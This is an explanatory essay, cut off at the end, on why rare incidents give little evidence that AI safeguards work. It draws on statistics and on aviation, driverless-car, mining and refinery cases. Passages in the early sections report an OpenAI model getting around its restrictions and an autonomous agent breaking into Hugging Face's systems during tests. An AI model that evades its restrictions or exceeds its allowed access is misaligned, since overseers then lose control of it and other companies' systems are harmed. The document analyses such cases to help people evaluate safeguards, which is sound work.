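# Why real-world incident data is weak evidence that AI safety measures work, and why proxies replace it

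## What it would take to validate a safety measure with real outcomes

AI safety measures include testing a model before release and holding it back if it does badly, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and building filters and monitors into the finished product. The outcome is the harm that a measure aims to prevent, such as a death, an injury or a theft. Validating a measure means showing with evidence that it reduces that harm or, if the measure is a test, that its score predicts the harm.

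The natural way to check a safety measure is to see what happens after it is introduced. Regulators of medicines and cars have long learned from such evidence, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). For instance, reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination and led to a new dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. AI has little comparable evidence so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found only limited evidence that current ways of managing AI risk work in practice. It attributes this partly to a lack of monitoring and incident reporting. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Better reporting would help, but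 much of the difficulty is statistical and would remain even if every incident reached a database.

### A year without a disaster

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, activated safeguards it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help somebody build a biological weapon. If a year passed without anyone carrying out such an attack with Claude's help, that would be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

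How much a year without an attack supports a safety measure depends on how likely such a year was anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is 2% without safeguards and 1% with safeguards that work. A year without an attack then has a probability of 0.99 if the safeguards work and 0.98 if they do nothing, a ratio of about 1.01. Someone who started at even odds should multiply those odds by 1.01, which raises their confidence in the safeguards from 50% to 50.3%. Even safeguards that stopped every attack would only raise it to 50.5%. These percentages are invented, but the result is much the same for any disaster that was already unlikely.

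OpenAI made a claim of this kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model got around restrictions on what it could do. OpenAI then added safeguards, restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Those weeks may well be stronger evidence than the year without incidents in the example, because the earlier failures appeared during limited use and so were probably not very rare. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model misbehaved before the pause or how much work it has done since, so readers can't work out how much stronger the evidence is.

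### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

People cite incident data to support at least four claims: that a kind of failure is possible, that it happens at a certain rate, that a safety measure changed that rate, and that an evaluation score predicts the rate.

A single incident can show that a failure is possible. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had compromised parts of its production infrastructure, and that OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own internal cybersecurity tests. That one case is enough to show that an AI agent under test can break into another company's systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a method of searching for failures raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced failure favours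 "this model can do it" over "this model cannot" by a factor of 100. A search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a model that fails very rarely will usually pass too.

The same single failure is weak evidence of how often a model fails. Kaur considers a hypothetical 520-prompt test of two models, one that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and one that does so once in 2,000. Exactly one harmful answer is only 1.54 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one. A result with no harmful answers is 0.77 times as likely, which lowers the probability that the tested model is the worse one from 50% to about 43%.

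Measuring how often something happens requires a rate, which is the number of events divided by the amount of exposure, meaning use in which harm could have occurred. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) translates this into one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Leaving out exposure can reverse a comparison. If one chatbot had 12 incidents in 40 million conversations and another had 5 in 2 million, the second would have fewer incidents but more than eight times the rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about crash reports for driverless cars, in which a company whose cars drive more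 miles has more chances to appear.

A rate based on a handful of events is also imprecise, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the same study. Kaur works through a figure that Anthropic published for an early model, Claude 2, which gave a response judged harmful on 4 of 328 test prompts. That is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper bound is about nine times the lower. The denominator is also a problem, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, while users receive individual responses. The rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic published.

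Showing that a safety measure changed how often harm occurs requires two rates, one with the measure and one without it, from conditions similar enough that the measure is the main difference between them. Lin and colleagues list what has to match, including the definition of the event, the exposure, the setting and how the data came about.

Anthropic accidentally came close to running half of such a comparison. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company discovered that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A later review by another Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from testers whose job was to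 provoke failures. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The filters were off for eleven months and, as far as anyone can tell, no harm resulted. That doesn't show the filters are useless, because the users were contractors with assigned work, and people who want to build a biological weapon are so rare that the group may have included none. Measuring the filters' effect would require comparing this group with a similar one that had the filters on. That group would very likely have had no incidents either, and the effect would still be unknown.

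OpenAI's replay test compared better-matched conditions. OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. This is decent evidence that the safeguards helped on those tasks, but weaker evidence that they would help on new ones, because OpenAI designed them after seeing the failures.

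Anthropic (2026), in a report on misuse of its models, uses the word "uplift" for the extra harm people do with AI compared with what they would have done without it. Estimating uplift requires a record of attacks without AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect that record to disappear as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work in ways outsiders cannot see.

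Showing that a test score predicts harm requires the most evidence. Researchers need a set of systems or versions, each with a score from before release and a harm rate from after it, to check whether the two are correlated. OpenAI says that its models behaved more safely in production after they improved on tests built from real incidents, which is the right sort of observation, but it gives no numbers. If developers withhold the models that fail a test, only the models that passed have real outcomes to compare.

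### From behaviour to harm

A dangerous answer from a model does not usually hurt anyone. Other things have to go wrong as well, and researchers who model AI risk write this down as a product. Murray and colleagues multiply how often a triggering event occurs, the probability that the whole sequence then runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For misuse, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a version that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it, and the probability that the misuse ends in harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

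P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is its severity and A is the degree of automation, from a human who decides everything to a system that acts alone. The middle term is the chance that a failure gets past whatever stands in its way. Their example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because faulty software kept placing orders before anyone stopped it.

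Srivastava and Sah then infer from this one loss that each software deployment at Knight had a 98% chance of failing. This doesn't follow, because they treat the loss that occurred as if it were the average loss. The loss shows only that a failure was possible. Estimating how often deployments failed would also require knowing how many succeeded.

Leaving severity aside and adding exposure gives a simple way to count:

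expected harms = exposure × P(failure per use) × P(harm | failure)

Suppose an AI model has 100 million conversations in a year, gives a dangerous answer in one out of 100,000, and one in 1,000 dangerous answers leads to harm. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers and one expected harm. In the other 999 cases, the user loses interest, lacks the materials, or is stopped by a bank, a colleague or a locked door. If a new training method halves the rate of dangerous answers, the expected number of harms drops from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of seeing no harm at all rises from 37% to 61%. A year without harm is therefore quite likely whether or not the training worked. The number of dangerous answers drops from 1,000 to 500, and a developer able to count them would almost certainly notice. But fewer dangerous answers means less harm only if the share that leads to harm stays at one in 1,000.

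Evaluations measure the system's behaviour, which is the failure rate in this formula, under test conditions that may differ from real use. Training methods target the same rate, and developers usually judge them by running evaluations again. Filters, monitors and human review act between the failure and the harm, and a developer can track them in its logs, if they exist. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that disabled the filters had also disabled logging. Anthropic's standard for its ASL-3 safeguards, robustness against persistent attempts at misuse, also concerns the system's behaviour rather than the number of attacks in the world.

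Incident reports mostly cover the end of the chain, when harm has occurred or nearly occurred, and they seldom identify which step failed. Jackson and colleagues note that such records often establish that something happened without detailing the tools or AI capabilities involved, and that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Hardly anyone observes the middle of the chain, where people try something and give up.

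### The argument in premises

The case against relying on outcomes can be set out in six steps.

1. Serious outcomes are rare. The catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not occurred at all.
2. Evidence of them arrives late. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to an AI system, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.
3. They have other causes. Harm also rises and falls with the number of users, the skill of attackers and the strength of defences. Such confounders can hide the effect of a safety measure or imitate one.
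4. Release decisions cannot wait. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out.
5. Decisions therefore rest on proxies, quantities that stand in for the outcome because they are quicker, cheaper or more frequent. Murray and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, which is a source of risk, and set none for the risk itself.
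6. Sparse outcomes then cannot reveal when a proxy has gone wrong. Test scores could improve for years while the danger stayed the same, and the incident record would look no different.

The first three steps are claims of fact, and they hold for some harms far better than for others. AI-assisted fraud is common. A car crash comes to light the same day. A developer that switches a safeguard on for a random half of its users has dealt with most confounders, if it can justify leaving the other half without. Murray and colleagues also point to biological weapons as a case where an empty record is useful, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. (The limit applies to the total risk. It does not divide the credit among safeguards, police work and the plain difficulty of the task.)

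The fourth step is partly a matter of choice. OpenAI did pause its long-running model, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* says developers learn safety through iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and correcting what goes wrong, instead of from theory alone. For frequent, mild failures, this is a serious answer to the whole argument, because outcomes arrive quickly and the harm is tolerable. It is a much weaker answer for catastrophes because, as Jackson and colleagues note, nobody can show that a risk model is valid if it has never faced real outcomes, yet the model is meant to help avoid those outcomes.

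They do not consider this hopeless, and their suggestions relate to the sixth step. One is to validate a model in parts by checking individual links in the chain where data exist, even if the final harm has never happened. Whether this can expose a failing proxy depends on how closely the testable links are tied to the final harm.

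## Sparsity: how little a record without incidents proves

Rare complications pose the same problem for surgeons as rare harms do for AI developers. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications, of a rule the statistician Hanley had published in 1983: if none of n patients has a complication, the risk may still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can therefore rule out only risks above about 3%.

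### The rule of three

The rule follows from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ and the exposure is T, the expected number of events is λT and the probability of seeing none is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record, meaning a stretch of exposure in which nobody observed an incident. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

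e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

λ ≈ 3/T

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. The same formulas work for patients, prompts or miles, as long as the events are rare.

A chatbot that has had 100 million conversations with no known harm could still be causing 3 harms per 100 million conversations. If its developer then learned of 3 harms in the next 100 million, it would have little reason to think the chatbot had become worse. Even if the rate of harm is constant, three harms across two equal periods have a one-in-eight chance of all falling in the second.

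The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it can mislead people who use it to compare treatments. Suppose surgeons have used one technique 100 times and another 1,000 times, both without complications. The limits are 3% and 0.3%. The second limit is lower only because surgeons have used that technique more, so the technique may be no safer than the first.

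### Flight software and driverless cars

Demonstrating compliance with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that one copy of software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

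Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as its bugs are fixed. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

A test without joint failures is weak evidence that redundant systems fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs control an aircraft by majority vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours. If they instead share a weakness that makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure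 by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence predicted.

AI developers who stack safeguards face the same difficulty. They can multiply a filter's failure rate by a monitor's to get a very small combined rate, but that rate is correct only if attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the monitor. A record without incidents is usually far too short to show that.

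Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London approached the problem as one of updating beliefs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, restates one of their results: a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running equally long again. This holds for somebody who starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible. After T clean hours, the probability of another t clean hours is then

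P(t more clean hours) = T/(T + t)

which is one half when t equals T. A program with one clean year behind it has a 50% chance of a second and only a 10% chance of nine more.

Testing can show that a system is reliable enough when the requirement is modest. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, acts only when the reactor needs to shut down, so engineers count these demands instead of hours of operation. According to Littlewood, 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the software fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 give the same confidence for at most one failure in 10,000. Engineers ran the larger test, but its cases were not statistically representative of real demands, and the experts who weighed all the evidence accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the original one in 10,000.

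*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the equivalent claim about injuries. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the time of the study.

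A perfect record is the easiest case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, calls the 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. That is a fair criticism of the years, though not of the miles. It also concedes the point that matters for release decisions: fleets of that size are cars in ordinary service, and the proof that they are safe enough would arrive long after somebody had decided to sell them. (Waymo's mileage, too, grew large only once its cars were carrying passengers.)

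### Comparing two rates

Comparing incident rates between groups with and without a safety measure takes far more exposure than putting a limit on a single group's rate.

Let a be the rate of harm without the measure and b the rate with it, and let each group have exposure T. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √((a + b)/T). Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

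a − b = 2.8 × √((a + b)/T)

T = 7.84(a + b)/(a − b)²

Vaccine researchers use this formula to plan trials, and *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* credits it to Smith and Morrow. It applies equally to workplace injuries and chatbot harms. Multiplying T by a gives the expected number of incidents in the unprotected group. If the measure halves the rate, b is a/2 and the expected number is 7.84 × 1.5/0.25, or about 47. The last column below assumes one harm per 100 million conversations.

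| Reduction in harm | Expected incidents without the measure | Expected incidents with it | Conversations in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 24 | 4.7 billion |
| 20% | 353 | 282 | 35 billion |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 | 149 billion |

A developer with 100 million conversations a year in each group would need 47 years to detect that a measure had halved the harm. If the model gave a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, the developer could detect a halving of that rate in about 17 days.

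Small improvements are harder to detect, because halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the exposure needed. Kalra and Paddock found that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers' death rate, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock point out that these figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If researchers had to measure both rates, they would need about 32 billion miles in each group to detect the 20% improvement, by the formula above.

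### When one failure outweighs a clean record

A study that is too small for a significance test can still be some evidence. For a clean record, the likelihood ratio of rate a against rate b follows from the Poisson formula:

likelihood ratio of a clean record = e^(−(a − b)T)

Since aT and bT are the expected numbers of incidents, the strength of a clean record as evidence depends only on the difference between them. In Kaur's 520-prompt test, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.52 at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.26 at a rate of 1 in 2,000. A clean result is therefore e^(−0.26), or 0.77, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly separates the two. The figure of 520 comes from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

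The same test is quite informative at higher rates. If the two models' rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the expected numbers of harmful answers are 5.2 and 2.6, and the safer model is about 14 times as likely to give none. Kaur also calculates that a model with a rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 prompts without a harmful answer. (This is the rule of three again, since 3/300 is 1 in 100.) For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same standard requires about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the eight public test sets Kaur examined contains.

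The ratio for exactly one failure has an extra factor:

likelihood ratio of one failure = (a/b) × e^(−(a − b)T)

For very rare harms the exponential is close to 1, so a clean record barely changes the odds that the model is the more dangerous one, while a failure multiplies them by nearly a/b. In Kaur's comparison a is always twice b. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts almost doubles the odds, and a clean result lowers them by about 0.25%.

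As harm becomes more common, a clean result becomes stronger evidence relative to a single failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the worse model's failure rate is about 1.3 in 1,000, and above that rate the clean result is stronger. At about 2.7 in 1,000, a single failure is no evidence either way, and at still higher rates it favours the safer model. A tester who expected five harmful answers from the worse model and two or three from the better one should be somewhat reassured by seeing only one.

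Failures are much stronger evidence when the two hypotheses about the failure rate are far apart. Suppose engineers want to know whether a control system fails once in a billion hours or once in 100,000 hours. If it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the odds of the worse hypothesis drop by 1%. If it fails once in that time, the odds rise by a factor of about 9,900. Claims of extreme safety are therefore very hard to confirm, even though they are easy to refute.

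Skilled attackers can also provide stronger evidence. Kaur imagines a team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one attempt by this team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But the team needs to know both percentages, because if it broke every model 90% of the time, a failure would not help tell unsafe models from acceptable ones. Measuring the first percentage also requires a model that is known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them.

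### Trials that are not independent

All of these formulas assume independent trials and a constant rate. Test prompts often violate the first assumption because many share a template, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

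Conversations in real use are clustered too, because thousands of people may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, in the same week once somebody publishes it. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence about the next month than it would be if the conversations were independent.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies driverless cars, assuming that one mile may affect the next, and finds that more testing is needed after several failures in a row than after the same number of scattered failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can change a reliability assessment considerably.

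In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini grants that these assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on the best possible case. If a record is too short to support a claim even when nothing changes and every trial counts in full, it is also too short in practice.

### Adding to what engineers already know

In the same message, Strigini agrees with Kalra and Paddock that anyone whose only evidence is miles without accidents will have to wait a long time. But a company that builds a driverless car has also reviewed the design, run simulations and tested the backup systems. Safe driving adds to the confidence that this work has already justified, so the company may need fewer miles.

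Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with new data, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a prior in detail, and when the data contain no failures, those details largely determine the conclusion. Strigini's group therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

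Suppose a developer wants to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and earlier evidence makes the developer 80% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable prior then puts 80% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. It puts none on much higher failure rates, because a safeguard that failed so often would almost certainly have failed during the test, and a clean record would have ruled it out. An unacceptable safeguard is hardest to distinguish from a good one when its failure rate is just over the limit.

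After 1,000 clean uses, the calculation is as follows:

good safeguard: 0.80 × e^(−0.1) = 0.724

bad safeguard: 0.20 × e^(−1) = 0.074

confidence in the claim = 0.724/(0.724 + 0.074) = 91%

After 2,000 clean uses the confidence is 96%. A developer who started out only 20% sure would have reached 38% after the first 1,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used this method on RAND's question. They assumed that a company aims for cars 100 times as safe as human drivers and has some prior confidence θ of having succeeded. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs a clean record of

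n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

miles, where p is the human death rate per mile, ε is a hundredth of that, and 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. If θ is 90%, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 10%, it is 476 million. At 50% the formula gives 273 million, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock found without any prior. And at 95% it gives zero, because the company was already as confident as it wanted to be.

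So the reduction in required testing comes entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be sound after long use. They also expect most of the confidence to come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods but can't yet prove that the machine-learning parts are correct. Developers of safeguards for language models have little history to draw on, either for similar systems or for simple backups.

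Once deaths occur, the method can also require far more miles than RAND's. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues found that the company would need 79 billion miles to support its claim, compared with 5 billion by RAND's. The company also needs more miles if it replaces the car with a new version after the 69 million clean miles. If it is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million. If it is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the first version needed, because the company's initial confidence in the first design doesn't apply directly to the new one.

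Some statisticians object to the caution itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should put everything they know into a full prior. Deliberately pessimistic numbers can backfire when they are used in a later calculation. Salako and Muhammad accept part of this, noting that no prior is conservative for every purpose. The least favourable prior for a claim about the failure rate, for example, may be too optimistic for a claim about the next 1,000 uses. The conservative method still has an advantage for release decisions, because a sceptic can see exactly which beliefs the result depends on. But it does not make extreme claims testable. In the safeguard example, no number of clean uses could justify a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, because the developer had no evidence about rates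 below that.

### Harms that have never occurred

For some of the harms that worry AI developers most, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, there are no recorded incidents and the rate without safeguards is unknown. Kaur notes that estimates for such categories are contested and largely unmeasured. We would expect a record of zero if the safeguards stopped every attacker, but we would equally expect it if nobody capable of an attack ever tried. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is exactly 1, however long the record becomes.

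A long clean record can rule out only the combination of a serious threat and useless safeguards. Suppose an observer gives the safeguards a 50% chance of stopping every attack and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Independently, the observer gives a 10% chance that the threat is real, meaning that attacks would eventually succeed without safeguards. Even an endless clean record eliminates only the case in which the threat is real and the safeguards do nothing, which had a probability of 5%. The observer's confidence that the safeguards work can therefore rise to at most 0.50/0.95, or 53%. If the observer had put the chance of a real threat at 50%, the limit would be 67%.

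Raising that ceiling requires evidence about the threat from a source other than the count of attacks. If a developer's logs showed that the filters had blocked several people with the skills and materials to carry out an attack, the observer would know the threat was real and the filters had stopped at least some of it.

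## What minor incidents, near misses and single failures can show

If serious harms are too rare to count, we can count smaller events that happen more often. Workplace safety managers have relied on this idea for almost a century. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses, which could have hurt somebody but did not. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Nobody can check the numbers because Heinrich's original data are no longer available.

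If the ratio held, counting minor harms or near misses would save developers a lot of time. In the earlier example, a developer needed 47 years to detect that a safety measure had halved a serious harm. If minor harms were 29 times as common and the measure halved them too, the developer would need about 19 months. With near misses, it would need about eight weeks.

This only works if the measure affects small and large events equally, which usually requires them to share causes. A stable ratio of small to large events in past data is not enough. Suppose a factory has had 29 minor injuries for every major one for many years, and most of the minor ones are cut fingers. If it hands out better gloves, minor injuries will fall sharply, but its boiler will be just as likely to explode.

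### Construction companies and mines

American employers commonly judge safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Companies use it to choose contractors and evaluate managers. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tested the rate on 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. The best model predicted the recorded rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the paper describes the rate as 96% to 98% random. It also found no association between injury rates and deaths.

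Injuries have causes, but the number a company records in a given period varies by chance even if nothing about its safety changes. A company that averages one injury per 200,000 hours will record none in 37% of such periods, one in another 37% and two or more in 26%. A company that records one injury in 200,000 hours could have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. This noise hides real differences between companies for a long time. Hallowell and colleagues found that past rates became reasonably good predictors only after 100 months or more, by which time most companies have changed their management, their safety programmes or even their business. So recordable injuries, which were supposed to solve the problem of sparse data, are themselves too sparse for most companies to learn much from.

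The finding of no association with deaths is harder to interpret, because the article does not give the number of deaths or a confidence interval for the association. It also puts the total exposure at 3.26 trillion hours, which cannot be right, since the ten companies would have needed about 109 million full-time workers. If the true figure is 3.26 billion, they had about 109,000. At the usual death rate in US construction, roughly 10 per 100,000 workers a year, about 160 workers would have died in 15 years. With so few deaths spread over 1,800 monthly company records, the analysis would probably detect only a fairly strong association.

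Research on US mines seems to contradict this result. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether incidents in one year predicted deaths in the next. The data include 668 fatal years, each a year in which one mine had at least one death. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal year, before and after adjusting for hours worked and the other kinds of incident.

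| Incident in the previous year | Odds multiplied by | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the unadjusted association probably reflects size, because mines with more workers tend to have more incidents of every kind. After the adjustment, ordinary injuries predicted almost nothing. The construction study found something similar using recordable injury rates, which already account for size because they are divided by hours worked.

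Disabling injuries and events without injury still predicted deaths. About three quarters of the events without injury were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine, which can easily kill anyone underneath. Minor injuries, such as a twisted ankle, are poor evidence about the state of the roof. Severity also mattered. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had odds of a death in the next year 2.7 times those of mines that lost none, after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days had no detectable increase.

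The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The mining data also come from far more sites, and the law requires mines to report certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. Cooper reviews the wider research in *Take with a large pinch of salt* and considers the question open. He counts the mining work, including the follow-up *Lagging or leading?* by Yorio, Haas and colleagues, as strong evidence that injury data can predict deaths. But he also cites an Australian study in which miners kept dying while injuries that led to time off work declined.

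Yorio and Moore also conclude that mines can reduce the risk of deaths by reducing lesser incidents. This may well be true of rock falls, but it does not follow from the fact that lesser incidents predict deaths. Bad management might cause both sprains and deaths, in which case a campaign against sprains could leave the risk of death unchanged.

AI developers should therefore count small failures that can lead to the serious one. Fewer rude or mistaken answers from a chatbot would be very weak evidence about how much it helps people make biological weapons. It would be much better evidence if a smaller share of attempts got past one of several safeguards against weapons questions.

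### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a tall stack, evaporated and exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby temporary trailers and injured 180 other people. According to *CSB*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries.

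The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one worker at a time) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many). BP's personal injury rates had improved, and the panel found that this gave the company a "false sense of confidence" that its refineries were also controlling the risk of explosions.

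BP's injury figures could mislead even if they were accurate. A company can prevent falls with handrails and training, but it prevents explosions by inspecting pipes, repairing gauges and replacing dangerous equipment. On the day of the explosion, the gauge on the tower showed the liquid level falling while the tower was overfilling. Operators had reported problems with that gauge before the restart.

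Some earlier incidents at the refinery were better warnings of the explosion than slips and falls, because they shared a cause with it. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. It also found that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most previous restarts. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's former owner, investigated these events. The workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for plants where the main danger was a rare catastrophe.

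One explosion shows that a refinery can have a low injury rate and a serious explosion risk at the same time. It does not show that low rates are a bad sign, since many refineries with low rates have never exploded. People still inferred safety from low injury rates afterwards. In Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, an industry representative defended refineries by noting that they had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in all manufacturing. Bill Hoyle, a former investigations manager at the chemical safety agency, replied that Texas City had also had a very low rate. EHS Today reports that on the day the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, company officials were praising its crew for their low injury rate.

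### When a few losses make up most of the total

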